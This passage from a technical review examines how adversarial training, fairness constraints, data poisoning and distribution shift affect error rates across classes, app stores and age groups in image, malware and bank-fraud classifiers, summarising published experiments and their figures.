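Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for both automobiles and cats, but automobiles gained 50 points more. The gap had been zero only because the undefended model protected neither class. The stronger objection is to its effect on ordinary images, where accuracy fell by 24 points for cats and 5 for automobiles. On these figures, adversarial training improves overall accuracy for automobiles once about 7% of images are under attack, and for cats once nearly 60% are.

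Xu and colleagues compared classes of image, such as automobiles and cats, rather than groups of people. They suggest that a hardened face recognition system might protect ethnic communities unequally, but they did not test this. In a security classifier, the classes are "allow" and "suspicious", so a gap between classes is a difference between the rates of false positives and missed attacks. Any user group can have inputs in both classes. The result therefore suggests a risk to user groups mainly where one group's legitimate inputs resemble attacks more closely than another's, much as cats resemble dogs.

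Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two equally common classes, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. For example, suppose the compact class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that minimises ordinary errors is at 2.22, where the classifier misjudges 1.3% of the compact class and 3.0% of the spread-out class. If an attacker can shift any input by 1 towards the other class, the best boundary moves to 2.66. Because the compact class is more tightly clustered, moving the boundary away from it prevents more errors there than it adds in the spread-out class. But when nobody attacks, the new boundary lowers the error rate to 0.4% in the compact class and raises it to 4.7% in the spread-out class.

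In this example the average ordinary error hardly changes, so the wider gap is not just a side effect of a worse classifier. This is less clear with real images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 results for a baseline trained simply to minimise errors, which scored 91.4% on automobiles and 62.5% on cats. That gap is about as wide as the one Xu and colleagues found on ordinary images after hardening. The baseline averaged only 78% across all classes, so some of the gap may appear in any weaker model.

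*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 hardened models, 17 of them trained on CIFAR-10. It scored each class by the largest input change that a model is guaranteed to withstand. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the images. Models with higher average scores also had wider gaps between their best and worst classes.

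That last finding depends on measuring the gap in absolute terms. Shah and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average and gives the opposite result. It was between 0.10 and 0.15 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest scores, and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest. Cats, the weakest class in the highest-scoring model, scored 0.34, while the best class in the lowest-scoring model scored 0.17. A buyer who chose the model with the smallest absolute gap could get worse protection for every class.

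In security data, attacks are much rarer than honest inputs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* that hardening widens the accuracy gap between a common class and a rare one if both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In one of their examples, the common class is 7.4 times as large as the rare one, and a classifier can use four strong clues and 48 weak ones. With ordinary training, it misjudges less than 0.1% of each class. The attacker can alter inputs enough to reverse any weak clue, so the hardened classifier ignores all the weak ones. As a result, it misjudges half of the rare class even when nobody attacks, so if that class were fraud, it would miss half of all undisguised fraud.

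However, Hu and colleagues also showed that hardening can leave the gap unchanged or even narrow it when extreme values are common. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the gap added by hardening grew as the classes became more imbalanced. With CIFAR-10 photographs, it almost vanished when one class was five or ten times as large as the other, because even the ordinary model misclassified nearly all of the rare class. Payment amounts and network traffic can also contain extreme values, so the theory alone is not enough to predict how hardening would affect a fraud detector.

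Several methods are designed to spread the benefits of hardening more evenly. Xu and colleagues give more weight in training to classes whose errors exceed the average by a set margin. Later methods listed in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also vary the strength of the training attacks by class or concentrate on the worst-performing class. These methods rely on the class label that comes with every training image. Security services may lack equivalent labels for their customers, and a service that does not know its customers' ages cannot apply these methods to age groups.

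### Fairness constraints and the decision boundary

Equalising errors can also weaken a classifier's defences. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied models that pay a penalty in training when one group's error differs from the overall error. Their theory uses the same setting of a compact class and a spread-out one, and treats the two classes as the groups. With the numbers from the earlier example, three choices of boundary give these errors:

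| Boundary chosen for | Position | Compact, ordinary | Spread-out, ordinary | Compact, attacked | Spread-out, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Equal ordinary errors | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% |

Equalising the two classes' error rates on ordinary inputs moves the boundary towards the compact class, on which the classifier had made fewer errors. Many members of that class are then so close to the boundary that a small change can push them across it. The average error under attack rises from 9.6% to 11.3%, and all of the increase comes from the compact class. Tran and colleagues proved that in this setting the fair boundary has the smallest average distance to the data of any boundary between the two class averages.

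The same pattern appeared in neural networks that classified UTKFace photos by ethnicity or age. As the fairness penalty increased, the groups' error rates became more similar, but the photos' average distance to the decision boundary fell. Attacks then flipped more decisions, and the resulting error was up to 9% higher than without the penalty. Adding adversarial training increased the distance again but also caused more errors on unaltered photos.

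The groups in these tests were the classes that the networks had to predict, which is not true of user groups in a security classifier. But the login check in the theory section showed a similar effect. After the service raised group B's threshold to equalise false positives, an attacker could get past the check with a smaller disguise. This harmed B, the group that the change was meant to help. Giving an under-represented group more influence in training can also make that group easier to attack, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

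Tran and colleagues propose changing how training penalises mistakes. Common loss functions penalise an error more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme cases can shift the boundary a long way. Their "ramp loss" caps the penalty at 1. An input 4 units on the wrong side receives a penalty of about 4 under the common logarithmic loss but only 1 under the ramp loss. In their experiments, fair models trained this way made fewer errors under attack. The method reduces the conflict between fairness and robustness but does not remove it. The cap also weakens the correction of the worst mistakes, which may disadvantage a group if those mistakes are concentrated in it.

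### Poisoned training data

Poisoning attacks corrupt a classifier's training data, so the attacker does not need to disguise malicious inputs later. For example, a spam filter that learns from users' reports could learn from false ones.

Some poisoning attacks aim to widen disparities between groups. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo designed one that adds training examples chosen to make favourable decisions rarer for a disadvantaged group and more common for everyone else. They tested it on artificial data and on more than 6,000 criminal justice records. It worked when the attacker had full access to the model, and when the attacker had only similar data and developed the attack on a substitute model. Overall accuracy changed little, which makes the attack harder to notice. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020)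 introduced another attack, with a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up for a wider disparity.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, extended this attack to types of model that earlier methods could not easily target. They added examples that train the model to use group membership as a shortcut to the answer. They proved that enough of these examples will make one simple type of classifier decide by group alone, although the proof sets no limit on how many the attacker can add. They also warned that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors results for the affected group. That would be the case for a service that, like Telenor's, collected no demographic data.

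Other attacks target a single subgroup without changing results for everyone else. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subgroup as any cluster of similar inputs, which need not match a demographic category. The attacker can add training examples but cannot see the model or its exact training data. Adding 126 images raised the error on one subgroup of CIFAR-10 to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. On UTKFace, adding 29 photos raised one subgroup's error by 50%. These errors occur on the subgroup's ordinary inputs. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some subgroups in census data on income are much easier targets than others.

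Defences against poisoning can harm small groups too. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied defences that discard unusual training examples as probable poison. Legitimate examples from small groups are also unusual, so the defences removed them as well, and in one case accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%. Methods that help small groups can make poisoning more effective, because they give more weight to examples that the model finds hard to learn, and these can include poisoned ones. In tests on images of birds and faces, such methods selected at least 98% of the poisoned examples for extra weight, and in one case the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Combining the two approaches did not solve the problem, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues attribute this to both using similar signs to find their targets.

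Removing information about group membership may offer some protection. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a test on lung-cancer scans in which the researchers corrupted the training labels for patients of one sex. With unprocessed scans, the gap in error rates between the sexes came close to its maximum of 1. When the researchers first processed the scans to hide signs of sex, the gap stayed below 0.05. The effect is large, but the test used medical data and a crude attack.

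### From images to security data

An attacker trying to evade a security classifier cannot make many of the changes that image experiments allow, because the attack still has to work. A photograph is still a photograph after a program slightly changes every pixel, but a disguised malicious app has to keep running, a fraudulent payment has to go through, and a network attack has to reach its target.

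Other changes become easier because an attacker does not need to keep them too small to see. Many security features are also categories with no small steps between them, so a thief who makes a login appear to come from Norway replaces the country entirely. A fraudster who holds a printed photo up to a camera or has a language model rewrite a phishing email also makes a large change. A limit on changes in pixel brightness has no obvious equivalent for these attacks, and a limit on the attacker's money or effort might be more useful.

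Image experiments also usually attack every input, whereas in security most disguised inputs come from attackers. Disguise therefore directly increases missed attacks, and the relevant groups are often those the victims belong to. Honest users are affected indirectly, when a service hardens its classifier or lowers its threshold and false positives rise.

Researchers have begun to test classifiers on tabular data (records with named fields) using attacks that keep each record internally consistent. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used such an attack. In its tests, kernel machines were more robust than a neural network on phishing and bank-marketing data, but less robust on census data about income. Because the more robust classifier varied even between tabular datasets, results on photographs are weak evidence about robustness on payment data. The tests did not compare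 groups of users.

Few recent experiments on tabular data, including fraud data, report robustness separately for different groups of people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports it for men and women, but the task is predicting income rather than detecting security threats. Rivas and Frank trained classifiers on 45,222 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack could change only six numerical fields, such as working hours and age, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the results for their simpler model in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the rate was higher for men.

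| Training | Attack | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Gap in share of real high earners identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial | No | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the first gap | No | 9.1 | −3.0 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the first gap | Yes | 9.2 | −2.7 |

On the first measure, adversarial training seems to help equality, because the attack widened the gap by only 0.7 points after adversarial training, compared with 4.9 points after ordinary training. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. But on the second measure, which corresponds to a security classifier's detection rate, the adversarially trained model was less equal than the ordinary one, with or without an attack. The same was true of a small neural network. The comparison on the second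 measure is tentative, because Rivas and Frank ran each test only three times and the gap varied by 4 or 5 points between runs.

Limiting the first gap halved it. The attack still flipped only about 2% of correct decisions, so this fairness constraint did not make the model easier to fool, but it did reduce accuracy under attack by 4.6 points. The gap shrank mainly because the model predicted fewer high earners among men. On ordinary records, the share of real high earners it identified fell by 16 points for men and rose by 5 points for women. Similarly, if a security service required equal flag rates in two regions, the rates could move closer together because the classifier had started to miss more attacks in one of them.

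## Experiments with distribution shift in malware detection

Malware detectors face two kinds of distribution shift. One occurs over time, as criminals write new malware and ordinary developers change how they build apps. The other occurs because apps differ between stores and countries. Most experiments use Android apps because researchers can draw on AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 25 million apps that includes their dates and stores.

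Malware developers cause some of the shift over time deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which would let them revise whatever the tools detect.

### The F1 score

These experiments mostly report the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, also known as recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

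The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with 80% precision that catches 75% of malware scores 0.774, while one with perfect precision that catches 10% scores only 0.18.

Precision depends on the share of apps that are malware, so F1 does too. A detector that flags every app scores 0.18 when 10% of apps are malware and 0.95 when 90% are. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) trained a detector called MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.96 on a test set with the same share of malware and 0.30 on one with 10%. Estimates of the real share on Android ranged from 6% to about 19%, so the lower score was far more realistic.

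### Detectors that learned from the future

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, and DREBIN, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. Researchers had usually tested such detectors by shuffling a dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016.

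| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets overstates accuracy because malware comes in families of closely related programs. The training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family in the test set, including families that did not exist in 2014, which a detector trained that year could not have seen. Accuracy can also be overstated when the benign and malicious apps come from different years. A detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by checking for an Android function introduced after the malware was written.

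In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files, so the drop on Android may not be as large on other systems. The size of the drop also depends on the years chosen. In later tests by Chow and colleagues, described below, DREBIN's average score in the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on one dataset.

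A fall in F1 can come from more missed malware or more false alarms, and the score alone doesn't show which. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training data from 10% to 50%, its average F1 over the two test years rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.64. Missed malware fell from 3,851 apps to 1,793, but false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728. Phone owners might prefer the classifier trained on 50% malware, but honest developers would have nearly four times as many apps wrongly flagged.

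Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, reported the two errors separately. They assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (none from 2015) and trained four detectors on 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for the detector that did best on those held-out months:

| Test period | F1 | Missed malware | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
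| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the harm came from missed malware. Haque and colleagues suggest that false positives stayed rare because benign apps change less than malicious ones. An ageing detector of this kind therefore mainly harms phone owners and has little effect on developers. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024.

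### Shift between app stores

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why five detectors all scored higher on one widely used dataset than on another, even though both datasets covered the same years and followed the rules that Pendlebury and colleagues had proposed. One difference between the datasets was where the apps came from.

To isolate that difference, Chow and colleagues took 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from third-party stores, which they pooled because each store was small. They trained each detector on 20,000 apps, half of them malware, and tested it on 4,500 benign and 500 malicious ones. They repeated every test on three samples and averaged the F1 scores, which had a standard deviation below 0.03.

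The detectors have quite different designs. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. MalScan analyses the network of calls between an app's functions, RAMDA mainly examines permissions and sensitive functions, and HCC uses malware families to learn which apps resemble each other.

| Trained on | Tested on | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
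| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.524 | 0.813 |
| Third-party | Third-party | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Third-party | 0.265 | 0.247 | 0.298 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Third-party | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.290 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 0.348 |
| 80% Google Play, 20% third-party | Google Play | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.836 | 0.595 | 0.829 |
| 80% Google Play, 20% third-party | Third-party | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.625 | 0.373 | 0.706 |
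| Half from each | Google Play | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.789 | 0.576 | 0.799 |
| Half from each | Third-party | 0.659 | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.467 | 0.781 |

When trained only on Google Play apps, DREBIN scored 0.776 on other Google Play apps but 0.265 on third-party ones. Flagging every app in these test sets would score 0.18, so DREBIN lost most of its advantage over that baseline on third-party apps. None of the other four detectors scored above 0.298 on third-party apps.

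The 80/20 training mix, which reflects Google Play's larger market share, is probably closer to what a security company would use. All five detectors still performed worse on third-party apps, with DREBIN scoring 0.573 on them and 0.774 on Google Play apps. When the test set had the same 80/20 mix, DREBIN scored 0.712, and that number alone doesn't show the gap.

Third-party apps may be harder to classify, or the training data may have contained too few of them. Results for detectors trained and tested on a single source help separate these explanations. DREBIN's gap was 0.118 when each source had its own detector, and the 80/20 mix widened it to 0.201, so more than half of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of the apps. HCC's gap grew from 0.031 to 0.123, so most of it seems to come from the mix. The mix made almost no difference to MalScan's gap.

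Training on equal numbers of apps from each source narrowed the gap for every detector, but did not always help third-party users. DREBIN's third-party score rose to 0.659, matching a detector trained only on those apps, while its Google Play score fell by 0.034. HCC's gap nearly vanished. DeepDrebin's third-party score did not improve, and its gap shrank only because its Google Play score fell further.

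Chow and colleagues reported only F1 for these store tests, so they do not show whether phone owners or honest developers bear the cost. Suppose that DREBIN, trained on the 80/20 mix, misses 25% of the malware on Google Play and wrongly flags 2.1% of benign apps there, which gives the reported 0.774. Two very different situations on third-party stores would both give 0.573:

| Hypothetical case | Missed malware | False positive rate | F1 |
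|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 25% | 2.1% | 0.774 |
| Third-party, only misses increase | 52% | 2.1% | 0.573 |
| Third-party, only false alarms increase | 25% | 9.6% | 0.573 |

Haque and colleagues found that missed malware increased over time, but this is weak evidence about the effect of shift between app stores, because benign apps may differ more between stores than between years.

Chow and colleagues also had too few apps from each period to test stores and time together. If the third-party apps tended to be older or newer, some of the apparent shift between stores could be shift over time.

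Other recent experiments also found that detection performance fell sharply between data sources. *MARD* (2026) tested a detector called CL-Malware on two outside datasets. Its F1 was 0.95 on one, which implies that it caught at least 91% of the malware, and 0.74 on the other, where it caught 65%. On the second dataset, a system of AI agents that gathers evidence about what an app does reached 91% accuracy, compared with 78% for CL-Malware. This suggests that judging behaviour may transfer better than matching features, although accuracy again combines missed malware and false alarms. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) notes that datasets vary widely in the features they cover, so a detector may fail on a new dataset partly because the datasets record apps differently. The store experiment avoided this problem by taking every app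 from AndroZoo.

### The origin shortcut

Chow and colleagues also trained detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from third-party stores. On new apps sourced the same way, DREBIN scored 0.899, compared with 0.776 when all the apps came from Google Play. They then swapped the sources of the test apps, taking benign apps from third-party stores and malware from Google Play. DREBIN's score fell to 0.082, less than half of what it would have got by flagging every app. The other four detectors fell to between 0.061 and 0.080.

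The detectors had learned to recognise where an app came from. Origin predicted the correct label for every app in the training data, so the detectors could use any feature that indicated origin, such as an advertising library common in one store's apps. Neither the training data nor the first test penalised this shortcut.

A deployed detector that did the same would label third-party apps as malware and Google Play apps as safe, almost regardless of what the apps did. Developers who distribute outside Google Play would then face more false alarms, and people who installed malware from Google Play would get fewer warnings. Given the high test score, the security company would have no reason to look for a problem.

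This mistake is easy to make because researchers often get malware from special collections and benign apps from ordinary stores. In the dataset where all five detectors had scored higher, nearly all the benign apps were on Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets, more than half of which mixed apps from different sources. Mixing sources is harmless if benign and malicious apps come from each source in the same proportions, so not all of these results are wrong, but a high score on such a dataset needs checking.

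### From stores to people

People in some regions rely more on alternative app stores. Kleidermacher and colleagues point out that some of these stores check apps less strictly and that malware families may differ between regions. A dataset that represents the world's apps well could therefore represent one region's apps badly. They also argue that the malware reaching teenagers and older people may change at a different pace, because in their US survey teenagers installed security updates less often than others and older people kept their phones for longer.

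Researchers still know little about whether this makes protection worse for anyone. Malware infection rates vary greatly between countries, but Kleidermacher and colleagues found little research on whether biased training data is a cause. They said it was unclear how much unfair classifiers contribute to infections, which also depend on store policies and users' awareness of security.

The experiment by Chow and colleagues makes such a contribution more plausible, but it measured stores, and a store is only a proxy for a user group. Many people install apps from more than one store, and one store's users may differ in age, income and country. The third-party category is also broad. In AndroZoo, 29% of malware appears in Anzhi and 23% in AppChina, both Chinese stores, so results for the pooled category may be a poor guide to the risk for someone in Nigeria who downloads apps from websites.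 The largest gap, for detectors trained only on Google Play, may not apply to Google's own scanner, since Play Protect also analyses apps from other sources. The smaller gap under the 80/20 mix is a better indication of what a careful company might get.

The same store can also offer different apps to people in different places. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps*, collected apps from Google Play through servers in seven cities or countries, including Tokyo, Santiago and Luxembourg. Of 61,403 apps, 78% were available in all seven places and 17% in only one. More than half of the single-location apps were exclusive to Tokyo. A sample of popular Tokyo-only apps requested more permissions than the average across the seven locations, including permissions that give access to sensitive data.

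Alecci and colleagues then downloaded 382 apps in all seven places at the same time. For 33 of them, or 8.6%, the core file differed by location, although Android is designed on the assumption that this file is the same everywhere. They also identified 81,963 pairs of "GeoTwins", which are near-identical apps that a company publishes under separate names for different countries. For example, the Japanese version of the game *Unison League* requests the user's precise location, while the international version does not. But in more than 80% of a sample of 383 pairs, the two apps requested exactly the same permissions.

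These differences could matter to a detector such as DREBIN, which uses permissions as evidence. If benign apps in Japan request more sensitive permissions than those in the training data, the detector could wrongly flag more of them, as the login check did with honest users in group B. Alecci and colleagues raise the possibility of a detector clearing one regional version of an app and flagging another. They did not run a detector on the apps, so this remains a hypothesis, but it would take little work to test with the pairs they published.

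### Retraining and testing by store

The usual remedy for shift over time is to retrain the detector on newly labelled apps. Labelling is expensive, so many systems use active learning, in which experts label only the apps about which the detector is least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues measured what this gained for DREBIN over two years:

| Apps labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
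| 709 (1% a month) | 0.71 |
| 3,589 (5% a month) | 0.78 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 |

Labelling even a small share of the apps helped a great deal. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps would take nine days, and labelling the full set would take 900.

Newer methods still miss much of the malware. In *HYDRA*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on apps from 2016 and updated it every month until 2022. With 400 new labels a month, it missed 28% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.56%. With 50 labels a month it missed 33%, so eight times as many labels reduced the share missed by only five percentage points. A rival method missed 27%, but its false positive rate was more than twice as high.

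None of these experiments shows whether retraining helped users of all stores equally, and it may not have. If a company labels 400 apps a month at random and 5% come from a small store, it gets 20 labels for that store, perhaps two of them for malware. Active learning might do better, because a detector should be uncertain about unfamiliar apps. But a detector that relies on the origin shortcut can be confident and wrong, and active learning would then pass over the apps that could correct it.

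Another option is to postpone decisions about uncertain apps until someone can inspect them. This raised DREBIN's average F1 to 0.72 without retraining but quarantined 10,283 apps, about one in seven. If apps from small stores look less familiar to the classifier, their developers would have to wait for a decision more often. Kleidermacher and colleagues add that human analysts can misjudge apps when they do not know the local malware or the programming language.

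A company needs to measure a gap between stores before it can correct it. Chow and colleagues recommend keeping the mix of stores the same for benign and malicious apps, and reporting results for each store separately. For the reasons above, F1 alone would not be enough, but the same tests could measure both error rates without extra testing. With 500 malicious apps and 4,500 benign apps per store, the 95% confidence intervals would be about ±4 percentage points for a detection rate near 50% and ±0.4 points for a false positive rate of 2%. A test of that size would clearly reveal either of the two hypothetical explanations for DREBIN's gap.

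Such tests can still leave out malware that few antivirus programs recognise, because researchers usually take their labels from those programs. Researchers commonly count an app as malware only if at least four programs flag it, and discard apps flagged by one to three. In AndroZoo, this discards more than half of all flagged apps. When Chow and colleagues lowered the requirement from 15 programs to two in one dataset, HCC's average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.77. If antivirus companies know one region's malware less well, the test will leave out more of it and overstate how well the detector protects that region.

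If a gap appears, the company can add training data from the worse-served store or train a separate detector for that store. The two approaches worked equally well for DREBIN on third-party apps, but DeepDrebin scored 0.699 with a separate detector and 0.566 with the even mix. As with separate thresholds, a criminal can exploit separate detectors by publishing in the store whose detector misses the most malware.

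## Experiments on bank-account fraud data

The malware experiments compared app stores, which correspond only loosely to groups of people. Bank-account applications include the applicant's age, so researchers can count a fraud detector's errors separately for older and younger applicants.

In account-opening fraud, a criminal applies for an account in a stolen or invented name. Once the bank opens it, the criminal spends the whole credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments. The bank bears the loss because it cannot trace the person behind the application. Banks therefore use classifiers to reject suspicious applications. A false positive can leave an honest person without a bank account, and EU law gives residents a right to one.

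### One bank's applications and six synthetic datasets

Much of this research comes from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software. The data cover more than 500,000 account applications submitted through a large European bank's website over eight months, about 1% of which were fraudulent. The researchers train classifiers on the first six months and test them on the last two.

The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier flags 5% of honest applicants, then measure the share of fraud it catches. Banks impose a limit like this because customers they wrongly reject may go elsewhere. Among 100,000 applications with 1,000 frauds, a classifier that catches 75% of the fraud at this threshold rejects 750 criminals and 4,950 honest people. To compare two groups, the researchers divide the lower false positive rate by the higher one. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and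 they use 0.8, a guideline from US employment law, as the lowest acceptable value.

The bank's records are private, so Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published a synthetic substitute, the Bank Account Fraud suite, in *Turning the Tables*. They added random noise to the real records, trained a generative model to imitate them, and drew six datasets of a million applications each from its output. The records have 30 features and include three protected attributes: age, income and employment status. Most experiments split applicants by age, at about 50.

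In the bank's own data, older people made up about 20% of applicants, and 2% of the applications in their age group were fraudulent, compared with 1% for younger people. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer older customers more credit. If so, honest older applicants look riskier because criminals impersonate people their age.

The table lists the younger group first for the base dataset.

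| Dataset | Group sizes | Fraud rates | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | Resembles the bank's data |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | 1.1% in both | Smaller minority, equal fraud rates |
| Variant II | 50% each | 0.4% and 1.9% | Wider gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% each | 1.1% in both | Two extra features make fraud easier to detect in one group |
| Variant IV | 50% each | 0.3% and 1.7%, then 1.5% in both | The gap in fraud rates disappears after six months |
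| Variant V | 50% each | 1.1% in both | The extra features stop working after six months |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a popular method for tabular data, on each dataset, without any fairness constraint. On the base dataset, the versions that caught the most fraud had a false positive rate for younger applicants that was about 0.3 times the rate for older ones. At an overall false positive rate of 5%, they would reject roughly 3% of honest younger applicants and 11% of honest older ones.

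Unequal fraud rates explain only part of this disparity. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the rates are equal, although the results varied more. But Jesus and colleagues were surprised to find that models were about as fair on Variant II as on the base dataset, despite Variant II's much wider gap in fraud rates. Models were also about as unfair on Variant III, where the rates are equal, as on the base dataset.

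Variants IV and V add distribution shift. Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II, even though the two datasets have similar fraud rates in the training months. A theorem in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) helps explain why. If only the groups' fraud rates change, and fraudulent and honest applications in each group otherwise look the same as before, a fixed classifier keeps the same error rates within each group. Suppose it catches 60% of fraud in the group that used to have more of it and 30% in the other. With fraud rates of 1.9% and 0.4%, it catches 55% overall. When the rates become equal, it catches only 45%, because a larger share of the fraud is now in the group where it catches less. The theorem also implies that if honest members of the first group were rejected more often because fraud was more common in their group, they would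 still be rejected more often after the fraud rates became equal.

Variant V imitates criminals who learn to avoid the signs that used to give them away. The features themselves change, so the theorem doesn't apply. Detection fell much further relative to Variant III, and fairness did not improve.

The suite is better for comparing methods than for estimating how many people a bank wrongly rejects. Its synthetic records imitate applications to one bank for one credit card in one country. Applicants supplied many of the details themselves, and some may be false. The data also leave out anyone the bank rejected in earlier checks, because nobody knows which of them were criminals. Those checks covered little more than legal requirements, age and residence, so this gap is probably smaller than it would be if the bank had already used a strict classifier.

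### Adding one bias at a time

In real data, age groups differ in fraud rate, other features and size all at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a disparity. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* separated these causes by assigning the bank's real applications to two artificial groups, A and B. The researchers controlled how the groups differed and created ten random versions of each arrangement. They trained six kinds of classifier with 50 settings each, and for each version they examined the setting that caught the most fraud at a 5% false positive rate.

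| Difference between the groups | False positives in A | Missed fraud in A | Effect of hiding the group from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 90% or 99% of applicants | Same as B on average | Same as B on average | Little to correct on average |
| A has two or four times B's fraud rate | Higher | Lower | Balances the error rates |
| Fraud is easier to detect in B | Higher | Higher | Widens the gap in false positives |

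Group size alone caused no disparity on average, but when one group was very small, individual classifiers could be unfair to either group by chance. If the two test months contained a quarter of the applications, a group with 1% of applicants would have about 1,250 people and 12 frauds. If its true false positive rate were 5%, the measured rate could easily be from 3.8% to 6.2%. The detection rate would be far less certain because it would be measured on only 12 frauds.

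When group A had more fraud, its honest members faced more false positives, but the classifier missed less of the group's fraud. Chouldechova's identity implies such a conflict when precision is equal, and LightGBM's was similar in the two groups. Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, were the fairest classifiers in this test. Either hiding the group from the classifier or adjusting the training data to give both groups the same fraud rate was enough to balance the error rates.

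That success depended on the design of the experiment. Fraud was the only link between the artificial groups and the other features, so a classifier that was not given the group had no other way to treat the groups differently. A real applicant's age is also related to other features, such as how long they have lived at their address, so hiding age would probably achieve less.

The third arrangement was closer to that situation. The researchers kept group sizes and fraud rates equal but added two features that separated fraud from honest applications only in B. Both error rates were then higher for A. Equalising fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and hiding the group from the classifier widened the gap in false positives. A likely reason is that a classifier given applicants' group can learn to use the two features only for B. Without that information, it also applies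 them to A and rejects honest applicants who resemble fraudulent ones in B.

Random forests were the most unfair and most erratic classifiers in this arrangement, although they were the fairest when only fraud rates differed. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, also had less balanced false positive rates here than when fraud rates were unequal. A bank that chose a classifier for its fairness on one dataset could therefore find it unfair on another.

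Wrong labels could increase or reduce a disparity. In one test, the researchers relabelled honest people in A as criminals in the training data until A's fraud rate appeared to be twice B's. The classifiers then wrongly flagged A more often, and for LightGBM the disparity was larger than when A's fraud rate really was double. In the opposite test, A's true fraud rate was twice B's, and the researchers relabelled half of A's criminals as honest. Both error rates then tended to be similar across the groups.

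### When rejections become training data

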